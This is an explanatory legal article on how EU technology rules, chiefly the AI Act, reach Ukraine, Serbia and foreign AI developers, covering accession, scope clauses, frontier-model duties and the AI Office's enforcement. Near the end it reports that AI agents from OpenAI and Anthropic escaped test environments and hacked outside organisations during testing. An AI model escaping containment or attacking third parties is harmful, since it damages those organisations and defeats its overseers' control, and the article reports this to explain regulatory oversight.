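# How technology regulation spreads abroad through trade and accession, and what national courts do with it

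## What it means for a rule to apply outside the territory that made it

Governments make law for their own territory, but firms, ministries and courts in other countries often follow it. This is common in technology regulation, and the European Union is the best-studied source of such rules. Its data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016, and its Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) of 2024 have influenced lawmaking in countries that had no vote on them. Lawyers use the term "third country" for a state that does not belong to the union or treaty body that made the rule.

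In Ukraine, a candidate for EU membership, the AI Act matters for different reasons to developers, the government and judges. For a software developer in Kyiv, it is an incentive because it sets the terms for selling AI products to customers in the EU. The Ministry of Digital Transformation is drafting Ukraine's first AI law in line with the Act, and Delo.ua's *В Украине будет разработан закон об искусственном интеллекте* (in Russian) gives Ukrainian developers' free access to foreign markets as a reason. For the ministry, the Act is a condition of membership. The accession conditions that the European Commission gave Ukraine in March 2026 include bringing its law into line with European AI standards, according to SUD.UA's *Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine Will Have Its Own Legal Framework* (2026). A Ukrainian judge may consult the Act as a source of law when deciding what Ukrainian rules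 on AI mean or ought to mean.

National courts could help give the AI Act effect abroad, but so far they have mostly not done so. Staff rules on AI at the Supreme Court of Ukraine list the Act among their reference texts, beside a Council of Europe ethics charter for courts, but these rules are an office order for the court's employees and do not decide cases. Bernaziuk (2026), in *Integration of AI into the Justice System of Ukraine*, reviews seven Ukrainian cases that involve AI. In one, a party cited ChatGPT against the Supreme Court's own legal position; in another, an appeal court threw out a judgment because AI had generated its reasoning. None of his case summaries mentions the AI Act, although Bernaziuk sits on the Supreme Court and would be well placed to know of a ruling that applied it.

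A cabinet order of May 2025 gave the ministry until the end of 2026 to produce a legal framework aligned with the Act, but the ministry is not simply translating it. Kozhukhar and Petrenko (2026), in *Regulation of artificial intelligence*, describe a "bottom-up" approach and attribute it partly to uncertainty about the Act, which the EU was amending at the time, so a country copying it had to decide which version to copy.

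### Making a rule, applying it, and compelling obedience

The developer, the ministry and the judge all take account of the AI Act, and no EU official can give an order to any of them in Kyiv. International lawyers have a vocabulary for this gap. They divide jurisdiction, the legal authority of a state, into three parts. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, takes the definitions from the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Fourth)*, an influential summary of US foreign relations law:

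- Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law applicable to persons, property or conduct.
- Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply law to persons or things, in particular through courts and administrative tribunals.
- Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to use state power to compel compliance.

The division matters because international law limits each part differently. Suppose the Kyiv developer sells a product in Germany that breaks an EU rule. The EU prescribed when it passed a law covering that sale. A German court adjudicates when it finds that the developer broke the law. German officials enforce when they take the product off sale or seize money from the developer's account in Frankfurt. They cannot seize money from an account in Kyiv, because international law bars one state's officials from using coercive power on another state's territory without that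 other state's consent. If the developer has nothing in Germany, collecting the money depends on whether a Ukrainian court or authority agrees to help.

Limits on prescribing are much looser. Under the American Law Institute's earlier summary, the *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* (1987), a state may regulate conduct on its territory, persons and things present there, and its own nationals anywhere. It may also regulate conduct abroad that has, or is intended to have, a substantial effect on its territory, and certain conduct by foreigners abroad that threatens its security. The fourth edition bases these grounds on a more general requirement, a "genuine connection" between the state and what it regulates.

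Ryngaert discusses a hard case, a payment in US dollars whose only connection to the United States is that a bank clears it through an account there. If "territory" is read broadly, that connection is enough for US law to apply. Ryngaert thinks some territorial connections are too weak to count and regrets that the drafters left "territory" so open.

Lawyers also disagree about whether a state with a good connection to a case must still weigh other states' interests before applying its law. The 1987 *Restatement* treated such "reasonableness" as a duty under customary international law, the law that arises from the settled practice of states. The newer edition treats it only as a way of reading US statutes. Courts have given the duty little support. In *Wood Pulp* (1988) the EU's Court of Justice rejected the argument that deference to other states called the Community's jurisdiction over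 competition into question. In *Hartford Fire* (1993) the US Supreme Court applied American antitrust law to reinsurers in Britain that were already subject to British competition rules. Ryngaert concedes that there is too little state practice to make reasonableness a customary rule, but argues that general principles such as non-intervention and proportionality can serve some of the same purposes.

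The EU and the United States both have wide latitude to write rules about conduct abroad, but far less to enforce them there.

### Regulations, directives and the acquis

The EU makes law mainly through regulations and directives, and the difference between them causes trouble for countries outside the EU. Article 288 of EUR-Lex's *Consolidated Version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, one of the EU's two founding treaties, defines both. A regulation has general application, is binding in its entirety and applies directly in all member states. A directive binds the member states to which it is addressed to achieve a result, but lets national authorities choose the form and method.

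According to the Dutch central bank, DNB, a member state may not convert an EU regulation into national law, and national law must give way to the regulation. But parliament or government must turn a directive into binding national law by a deadline. The official EUR-Lex summary of directives gives the example of the EU's working time directive, which sets mandatory rest periods and a cap on weekly hours. Each member state then writes its own laws to apply them.

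The GDPR and the AI Act are regulations. A country outside the EU can copy a directive much as a member would, by passing a national law that achieves the result, but it cannot copy a regulation's direct applicability, which comes with membership. Krivokapić and Muftić (2026), in *Transposing the EU Digital Acquis*, call this a structural gap. They count more than thirty major digital regulations that the EU has adopted in about a decade, whereas it designed its accession procedure when directives dominated. Candidates must be ready to apply these regulations on the day they join, but they cannot apply them as EU law before then and have no official EU guidance on what to do in the meantime. They can amend conflicting laws, set up the authorities they will need, and pass stand-by acts, which are national laws that take effect only on the day of accession.

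All this forms part of the acquis (*acquis communautaire*), the body of EU law that a new member must accept. It includes treaties, regulations, directives and EU court rulings. A candidate country can negotiate when and how it adopts the acquis but has very little say over its content. The AI Act is part of the acquis, as EPI's *Aligning North Macedonia's AI Policy with the EU* points out, so every candidate has to deal with the Act whether or not it has an AI industry.

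After the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, have passed a law, two other EU institutions matter most for what happens next. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes new laws and checks that member states carry out existing ones. If a state fails to, for example by missing the deadline for a directive, the Commission can take it to court. In some fields the Commission also supervises firms itself. The Court of Justice, in Luxembourg, makes the final decision on what EU law means. Judges in member states can send it questions during a case, and the highest national courts generally must. The Court also rules on the Commission's cases against member states and can order a state that ignores its judgment to pay a fine.

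Copying EU law does not by itself place a non-EU country under the enforcement powers of the European Commission or the jurisdiction of the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg. If Ukraine misapplies a Ukrainian statute that resembles the AI Act, the Commission can complain, withhold money or slow down accession talks, but it cannot sue. A judge in Kyiv also cannot refer a question about that statute to the Court of Justice.

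### Four routes by which a foreign rule comes to matter

Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, distinguishes four ways in which EU rules spread, all of which writers often call the "Brussels effect." The distinction is useful because each way binds a different person to a different law.

A law can include a **scope clause** stating that it covers people outside the territory. The GDPR does so for some companies located abroad, and Greenleaf counts two such provisions in the AI Act. The usual technique is territorial extension, in which a link with the territory, such as a sale there, triggers a rule that is then applied to conduct abroad. EU law then binds the foreign firm directly, without any act by the firm's home state.

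A company that must follow EU rules for its European customers may decide to follow them everywhere. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* reports that many multinationals found one GDPR-style standard cheaper to run than a different privacy regime in each country. Anu Bradford, who coined the term "Brussels effect", made this narrower sense of it famous. Greenleaf names the AI developer Anthropic as an example for the AI Act. Where EU law does not reach, the firm has no legal duty to keep to the EU standard and can drop it when the costs and benefits change.

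A parliament outside the EU may model a law on an EU one. Greenleaf cites Chile as an example of a legislature following the AI Act. Once the new law is in force, it binds everyone the state's law covers as domestic law, and the state can amend or repeal it without the EU's permission.

**Treaties and membership conditions.** A state may promise to bring its law closer to EU law, or may have to do so to get something it wants. Greenleaf's version covers multilateral agreements and technical standards that adopt EU ideas. Agreements between the EU and a single country, and the conditions for joining the EU, also belong here because the pressure again falls on a government. A treaty binds the state under international law, while a membership condition leaves it legally free to refuse and stay outside. In either case, the rule usually reaches people and firms through national law.

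Treaties vary greatly in how much pressure they put on states to adopt outside rules. According to Galushko's *Influence of Law of the European Union on Legal Systems*, EU association agreements, often made with countries hoping to join, can set up joint bodies with power to take binding decisions, while partnership and cooperation agreements set up bodies that only advise. Russia's agreement was of the weaker kind, providing that Russia "shall endeavour" to make its legislation gradually compatible with EU law. Galushko notes that a partner state that ignores a recommendation incurs no legal liability, though it may find later integration harder. The strongest arrangement is the European Economic Area, a treaty that brings whole blocks of EU law into the legal systems of a few non-EU states.

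In practice the routes overlap. Serbia's data protection act copies the GDPR almost word for word, the director of the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, told CorD Magazine's *Accessing Digital Markets*. Serbia also owes the EU this kind of harmonisation under its association agreement, and it wants to become a member. A Serbian company that handles the data of customers in Germany may also fall under the GDPR's own scope clause. It can then be bound by nearly the same rules under both Serbian law, before a Serbian authority, and EU law, before a German one.

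### Who enforces the rule, and can rules for frontier AI travel?

Adopting another jurisdiction's law is easier than enforcing it. *Не лише закон*, an article by the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал, cites anonymous people in Brussels familiar with the subject, who said that Ukraine will also need supervisory bodies with money, technical expertise and testing tools, and then a record of actual enforcement decisions. The EU paid for the press tour behind the article, but the point does not depend on the sources' authority, because a duty that no one checks is easy to ignore.

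Krivokapić and Muftić sort the EU's digital regulations by who enforces them. National authorities enforce the GDPR, so a candidate country can build its own data protection authority and start work before joining. The Commission is almost the sole enforcer of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms. Under the AI Act, national authorities supervise domestic actors, while the Commission supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models, the models behind chatbots and many other products. The Commission does this through its AI Office, as Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) also records.

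A country can copy the text of such a law without having the European Commission to enforce it. SHARE Foundation's *Digital Governance in the EU and Beyond* (2025) argues that candidates such as Serbia and Montenegro will find it almost impossible to enforce rules against the largest technology companies without direct help from EU institutions. SHARE wants the region inside the EU's digital market, which gives it a reason to stress the difficulty, and a judgment about platforms may not apply to AI developers. The concern is still reasonable, because a small regulator would have to get information, and perhaps money, from a company with no office in the country. The first question is therefore whether a rule is enforced by a central body, meaning an authority or court above the states concerned, or by the receiving country's own courts and regulators.

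The second question is whether rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, can spread by any of these routes. The AI Act's nearest legal category is the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs to this category if the computing power used to train it exceeds a threshold. The European Commission's web page *AI Act* says the Act positions Europe to lead globally, but scholars disagree about how realistic that ambition is. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, contrasts the hope of a single global standard with the possibility that the Act is one approach among several and that regulators in different places adjust to one another as they learn.

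The EU supervises the AI Act's duties for frontier models centrally, through its AI Office. Ukraine can copy those duties into its own law, but it would then have to find someone in the country able to do the AI Office's work.

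## What EU law requires of frontier AI developers, and who enforces it

The AI Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. A system is a product that people use, such as ChatGPT, and a model is the trained software inside it. For the most part, the Commission enforces the rules for models and national authorities enforce the rules for systems. The model rules apply to any provider, meaning a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name, wherever its head office is.

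### Which models the rules cover

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market.

This wording contains no number, so the Commission's guidelines supply one. According to the web page *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) adds that a smaller model made from a larger one still counts if the larger one met the test.

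The stricter category is the general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. Under the Act, a systemic risk comes from the capabilities of the most powerful models and significantly affects the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because it could harm things like public health, security or fundamental rights. The risk must also be able to spread widely through the products that other companies build on the model.

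Under Article 51, a model belongs in this category if suitable tests and benchmarks show that it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes high impact capabilities once training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the guideline figure for general-purpose models.

Engineers commonly estimate a language model's training compute by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data, then by six. By this rough estimate, training on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with 70 billion parameters, which is under the threshold, and about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with 400 billion, which is over it.

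The main attraction of a compute threshold is that a developer can work out before training starts whether its model will cross it. Article 52, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. The drawback is that a more efficient training method can produce the same capabilities with less compute. The Act therefore lets a provider over the threshold try to show that its model's capabilities pose no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model under the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. It can change the threshold itself through a delegated act, which does not require the full legislative procedure.

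### What the Act tells providers to do

All providers of general-purpose models have four main duties under Article 53. They must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, and provide it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. They must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its limits and meet their own legal duties. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU generally also have to appoint a representative in the EU.

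Developers of open-source models, which anyone can use and modify, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model has systemic risk. A company that releases a frontier model as open source must therefore still document it.

For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four more duties:

- **Evaluation.** The provider must test the model with state-of-the-art methods and document the results. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.
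- **Risk mitigation.** It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level that may come from developing the model, selling it or using it.
- **Incident reporting.** It must track serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate.
- **Cybersecurity.** It must adequately protect both the model and the physical infrastructure on which the model runs.

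Article 55 does not say how many tests are enough or how much remaining risk is acceptable, and what counts as "state of the art" changes as the field does. The EU plans to fill in these details with harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Until such a standard exists, the main guide is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

### The Code of Practice

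The Commission published the voluntary Code on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The first two chapters, on transparency and copyright, cover duties under Article 53. The third, on safety and security, matters only to the few companies whose models have systemic risk.

Providers have the same duties under the Act whether or not they sign the Code. According to the Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, have confirmed that following the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. A provider that does not sign must persuade the Commission that it meets its duties by "alternative adequate means". Following the Code gives a signatory weaker protection than complying with a harmonised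 standard would. Compliance with a standard creates a legal presumption that the provider has met the duties the standard covers, whereas the Act only lets a provider "rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance.

The Safety and Security chapter contains ten commitments. Together they take a signatory through the following process:

1. The company writes a framework that explains how it will assess and control systemic risks over the life of its models, and gives the AI Office access to it.
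2. It identifies the risks of each model. Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; help with cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The company must also look for others.
3. It analyses each risk by testing the model, working out how harm could come about, and estimating how likely and how severe that harm would be.
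4. It compares the results with limits that it set in advance, usually levels of dangerous capability, and leaves a margin for error. If the risk is unacceptable, it must not simply go ahead. It has to add safeguards and assess the model again, or else delay, restrict or withdraw it.
5. It puts safeguards in place. Some concern the model's behaviour, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, and others protect its parameters from theft.
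6. It sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally before release, with the test results and its reasons for judging the risk acceptable. It updates the report when the risks change.
7. It makes named parts of the company responsible for each risk, keeps records, and reports serious incidents. The deadline for a first report runs from two to fifteen days, depending on the kind of harm.

The company makes the crucial choice at step 4, when it sets its own limit on how dangerous a model can be and still be released. The Code sets no common limit, but it makes each company commit to one in advance and then show its reasoning to the AI Office, which can compare that limit with those of other companies. This gives the AI Office much better information than it would otherwise have, but it still needs enough expertise to tell a sound risk assessment from one that merely suits the company.

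By September 2026 the Commission had listed 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The large Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are also missing from the Commission's list of signatories. If one of these companies offers a systemic-risk model in the EU, the AI Office has to assess the company's own compliance method.

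### The Commission's powers over model providers

According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11*, only the Commission can fine model providers, while each member state sets its own penalties under the rules for AI systems, within limits in the Act. The AI Office has no separate legal identity, so the Act's references to it are legally references to the Commission.

The duties for model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission says the AI Office spent the year between holding "technical compliance dialogues" with providers about how they assess and reduce risks. The office still prefers these talks and reserves its formal powers for cases where they are insufficient.

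The Commission can begin a formal case by requesting information under Article 91. It can ask for the documentation a provider must keep and anything else it needs to judge compliance. In the request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for false or incomplete answers.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission may appoint outside experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code.

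The Commission can then demand changes under Article 93. It can require a provider to comply with Article 53 or with the duty to appoint a representative. It can require safeguards against systemic risks if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also require a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The article does not expressly require an evaluation for that last power, but any such demand must be "necessary and appropriate". A provider can instead offer commitments to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make these binding and close the matter.

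The Act calls most of these demands "requests", but a provider that ignores one risks a fine. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the model rules, fails to answer a request for information, denies access for an evaluation, or does not carry out a measure. The maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover (its annual sales) in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. If *T* is turnover in euros, the ceiling is:

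maximum fine = the larger of 0.03 × *T* and €15 million

For a provider with a turnover of €200 million, 3% is €6 million. The fixed amount of €15 million is higher, so it is the ceiling, equal to 7.5% of turnover. For a provider with a turnover of €10 billion, the ceiling is 3%, or €300 million. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the ceiling is a larger share of turnover for smaller providers.

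These are maximums, and the fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. The Commission must also take into account a company's commitments under the Code, which gives companies another reason to sign. Before deciding, the Commission has to send the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. Collecting a fine from a company with no assets in the EU would be a separate problem.

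A provider can challenge the decision at the Court of Justice. The Court has "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. It can also review the Commission's other decisions under the Act, such as one that makes a provider's commitments binding (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 169*). No national court has an equivalent power over a Commission decision on a frontier model.

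### What stays with national authorities

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package called the AI Omnibus. The package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

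The Omnibus kept the Commission's powers over models and gave it more control over systems. The original Act allowed the AI Office to supervise a system that a company had built on its own general-purpose model. The amended Article 75 makes the AI Office the only supervisor of such systems, including those where the model and the system come from different companies in one group. It also gives the office sole charge of AI systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. Even where one company makes both the model and the system, national authorities still supervise some sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and products such as medical devices that have their own EU safety laws.

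If OpenAI offers a chatbot built on its own model, the AI Office supervises both the chatbot and the model. If a Spanish company uses the same model to build a tool for screening job applicants, a Spanish authority supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises only the model. If the Spanish authority cannot assess the tool without information that OpenAI holds, it can ask the AI Office to obtain that information, and the office has 30 days to pass on what it considers relevant. A Ukrainian or Serbian regulator enforcing a copy of the Act would have no right to the same help.

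The two kinds of supervision also differ in whether a company can refuse a request for information without risking a fine. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that, for AI systems under its sole supervision, the AI Office can send a simple request, which the company may decline to answer, or issue a formal decision backed by fines. For general-purpose models, a company can be fined for failing to answer a request.

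### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office gained its powers while AI developers were disclosing serious security incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during tests. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports that both companies told the Commission before they told the public, and describes these briefings as voluntary. The briefings suggest that developers in California already treated the Commission as an authority they should keep informed.

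KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reported that the Commission added 38 people to the AI Office as enforcement began. This may still be too few. A study by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, and companies that build on someone else's model can complain to the Commission if they think the model's provider has broken the rules.

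The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had already reported them on 26 August. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models, which the Commission did not name, and asked about security, independent testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues. Borak places the recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia, so the AI Office was using its powers on companies far outside the EU within a month of gaining those powers.

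In September the Commission said it was building its own secure test environments so that it would not have to rely on providers' own information, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Without them, its power to evaluate models would be hard to use against a company that disputed the results.

The AI Office then sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the hacking incidents, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, convened the scientific panel on 9 October, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reported that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European organisations, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments since. Lawyers dispute whether the Act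 covers models still being tested, according to Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

This was not yet a formal investigation, though several outlets called it one. The companies' replies arrived on 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not yet fined any provider under the model rules, so the Court of Justice had no fine to review.

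## Rules that reach conduct abroad through their own scope clause

The AI Office could send its first requests for information to companies in the United States and Asia because the AI Act's scope clause, Article 2, covers them. A company can still stay outside the rules by avoiding the link with the EU that the clause describes, so most of the hard questions are about what counts as a link.

### Extraterritorial application and territorial extension

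Joanne Scott's *Extraterritoriality and Territorial Extension in EU Law* (2014) calls a law "extraterritorial" only if it imposes duties on someone who has no relevant territorial connection with the state that made it. People often use the word more broadly, for any law with effects abroad. Territorial extension, Scott's other category, requires a relevant territorial connection, such as a sale or a landing, but whether the person has complied depends partly on what happened abroad. Scott argues that the EU rarely passes extraterritorial laws and often uses territorial extension.

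One of her main examples is aviation. Under the EU's Emissions Trading System, polluters must hand over an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. A 2008 directive extended the system to all flights departing from or arriving at an EU airport, including those of non-EU airlines, according to Jones Day's *EU Aviation Directive Triggers Thunderstorm in Otherwise Open Skies*. For a flight from San Francisco to London, then in the EU, the landing was the territorial connection, and the airline needed allowances for the whole flight, although most of the emissions occurred over North America and the Atlantic.

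Three American airlines and their trade association challenged the scheme in London, and the High Court referred the case to the Court of Justice. In *Air Transport Association of America and Others* (2011), the Court upheld the directive. It reasoned that an aircraft at an EU airport is physically in a member state and therefore fully under EU jurisdiction, and that the EU may require airlines that do business there to meet its conditions, even if those conditions take account of pollution that began elsewhere. The directive did not apply to aircraft that merely flew over the EU.

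The EU won the case but could not keep the scheme fully in force. China, India and the United States adopted laws that could stop their airlines from complying with it, and in 2013 the EU suspended it for flights to and from most countries outside Europe.

Scott calls the EU's approach "contingent unilateralism", meaning that the EU acts alone to push other countries into acting too. The aviation directive, for example, let the Commission consider exempting incoming flights from a country that had its own climate measures for those flights. Article 2 of the AI Act has no similar provision. A developer that sells its model in the EU has to follow the Act even if its home state has equally strict rules.

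Financial regulation is harder to classify. The EU's derivatives regulation covers some contracts between two non-EU firms if the contract has a "direct, substantial and foreseeable effect" in the EU. That effect may be the contract's only connection to the EU, since the firms may have sold nothing there. Scott's companion article, *The new EU 'extraterritoriality'* (2014), concludes that laws of this kind are neither clearly territorial nor clearly extraterritorial, and that they usually contain "safety valves" to prevent overreach.

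### What Article 2 covers

The main clauses of Article 2 use different links for AI systems and AI models:

| Who is covered | Link with the EU | Systems or models |
|---|---|---|
| Providers based anywhere, point (a) | They place a system on the EU market or put it into service there | Systems |
| Providers based anywhere, point (a) | They place a general-purpose model on the EU market | Models |
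| Deployers (organisations that use AI in their work), point (b) | They are established or located in the EU | Systems |
| Providers and deployers outside the EU, point (c) | Someone uses the system's output in the EU | Systems |

The remaining clauses cover importers, distributors and manufacturers that deal in AI systems, the EU representatives of foreign providers, and people in the EU affected by AI. The July 2026 amendments did not change this list, as the comparison of old and new wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* shows.

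The developer of a frontier model has duties under the model rules if the model is on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. A Japanese company that sold a model in France would have all of these duties, and a French company would have none if it sold its model only in Japan.

"Placing on the market" means making a model available on the EU market for the first time, whether paid or free. The Commission's examples, listed by Freshfields, include cloud services, phone apps, public download sites and APIs, which let other companies' software use a model. The model rules also cover a developer that sells only a finished chatbot built on its own model. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* cites recital 97, an explanatory statement at the start of the Act, under which a developer that builds its model into its own system and markets that system has also placed the model on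 the market.

The output clause, point (c), stops companies from avoiding the rules for AI systems by running them abroad. For example, a bank in Paris might send loan applications to a company in India, which scores them with an AI system and returns the scores. The Indian company has sold no AI product in the EU, but the bank uses the output there, so the Act applies.

The wording is less clear when output reaches the EU by accident. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024) notes that the article covers output that "is used" in the EU, while the matching recital refers to output "intended to be used" there. If a customer in India forwarded a score to Paris without the company's knowledge, the article would cover the company but the recital would not. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it, so a careful company would plan for the wider reading.

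### The authorised representative

Article 54 of the AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a model provider based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model has systemic risk. The Act also requires non-EU providers of high-risk systems to appoint a representative. The GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the EU's medical devices rules already use the same mechanism (Friedl, 2025).

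The representative must check that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation and met its other duties, and must keep a copy of the documentation for ten years. It must also give the AI Office the information needed to show compliance if the Office makes a reasoned request. The AI Office can take any compliance question to the representative instead of the provider, so it does not have to find the right department of a company in another country.

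If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the arrangement and immediately tell the AI Office why. But the provider chooses and pays the representative, and a representative that knows only what the provider tells it may never notice a breach.

A provider that appoints a representative may still have no money in the EU. Article 101 lets the Commission fine providers but does not mention representatives. In *Rondon v LexisNexis* (2021), a case about the similar role under the GDPR, the High Court in London held that a person could not sue the representative for the foreign company's breaches.

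### How the GDPR draws the line

Article 3 of the GDPR has two main tests for whether the regulation applies to a company. The regulation applies to a company with an establishment in the EU, such as a branch, when it processes personal data in the context of that establishment's activities, even if the servers are elsewhere. It also applies to a company with no establishment in the EU that offers goods or services to people there or monitors their behaviour there, whether or not those people are EU citizens.

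A company does not fall under the GDPR just because someone in Germany can open its website. According to the regulation's recitals, there must be signs that the company is seeking EU customers, such as prices in euros together with the option of ordering in a local language. The AI Act's output clause has no such test in its article, and a company can control whom it sells to much more easily than where its customers send a document.

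The GDPR's monitoring test also covers more foreign companies than the AI Act's model rules do. A company in New York that tracks people's movements in Madrid can fall under the GDPR even if it offers nothing to people in Spain. The AI Act's model rules impose duties on a New York developer only once it supplies a model in the EU or does something the Commission treats as equivalent.

### Hard cases for the model rules

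Suppose a developer in Singapore offers a model only to customers in Asia, and one of them uses it to write a report for a colleague in Berlin. The EU's model rules do not apply, because the model has not been on the EU market. If the developer also runs the chatbot that produced the report, the output clause may cover the chatbot as a system. The developer would then have the duties for that type of system, but would still not have to assess the model's systemic risks.

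If the customer builds the model into an app and sells the app in Spain, however, the Commission considers the model to be on the EU market and treats the Singapore developer as its provider, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. If the developer has explicitly excluded use in the EU, the app maker becomes the provider instead. The AI Office then has a company to deal with, but a small app maker is unlikely to have the training records or be able to test a frontier model properly.

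**Open weights downloaded in the EU.** Some developers publish a model's weights (its parameters) so that anyone can download and run it. The Commission counts posting a model on a public download site as placing it on the market, so a developer in China that does this without restriction can become a provider in the EU. If the model has systemic risk, the developer also needs a representative.

A developer can try to avoid EU rules by excluding EU users in its licence. Meta's terms for Llama 4, released in 2025, withheld rights in the model from people and companies based in the EU, though they allowed Europeans to use products that others had built on it. No court has decided whether such a term keeps a model outside the scope of EU rules when people in Europe can still download it.

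Companies that modify a downloaded model seldom take over the original developer's role. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says they become providers only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that would mean more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which few companies could afford. So the original developer is usually the only company with the full duties, and it cannot recall copies others already have.

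AI companies use unreleased models internally to write code and do research. Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But the Commission considers a model to be on the market if its developer uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

The Commission's position is open to challenge. The Act's definition of "putting into service" includes a company's own use of AI systems, but not of models. Recital 97 says that the model duties do not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. The Commission has in effect inferred from this exception that the duties apply to other internal uses. A developer could reply that it cannot have placed a model on the market if it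 has supplied the model to nobody. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that they do not bind providers, but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The Act's exclusion for testing may cover incidents like the hacks that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models carried out during tests. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of AI systems, and an agent that escapes from a closed test does not clearly fit it. If an unreleased model has no role in any product, its developer has a good argument that the model rules do not yet apply to it.

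### Orders with worldwide effect

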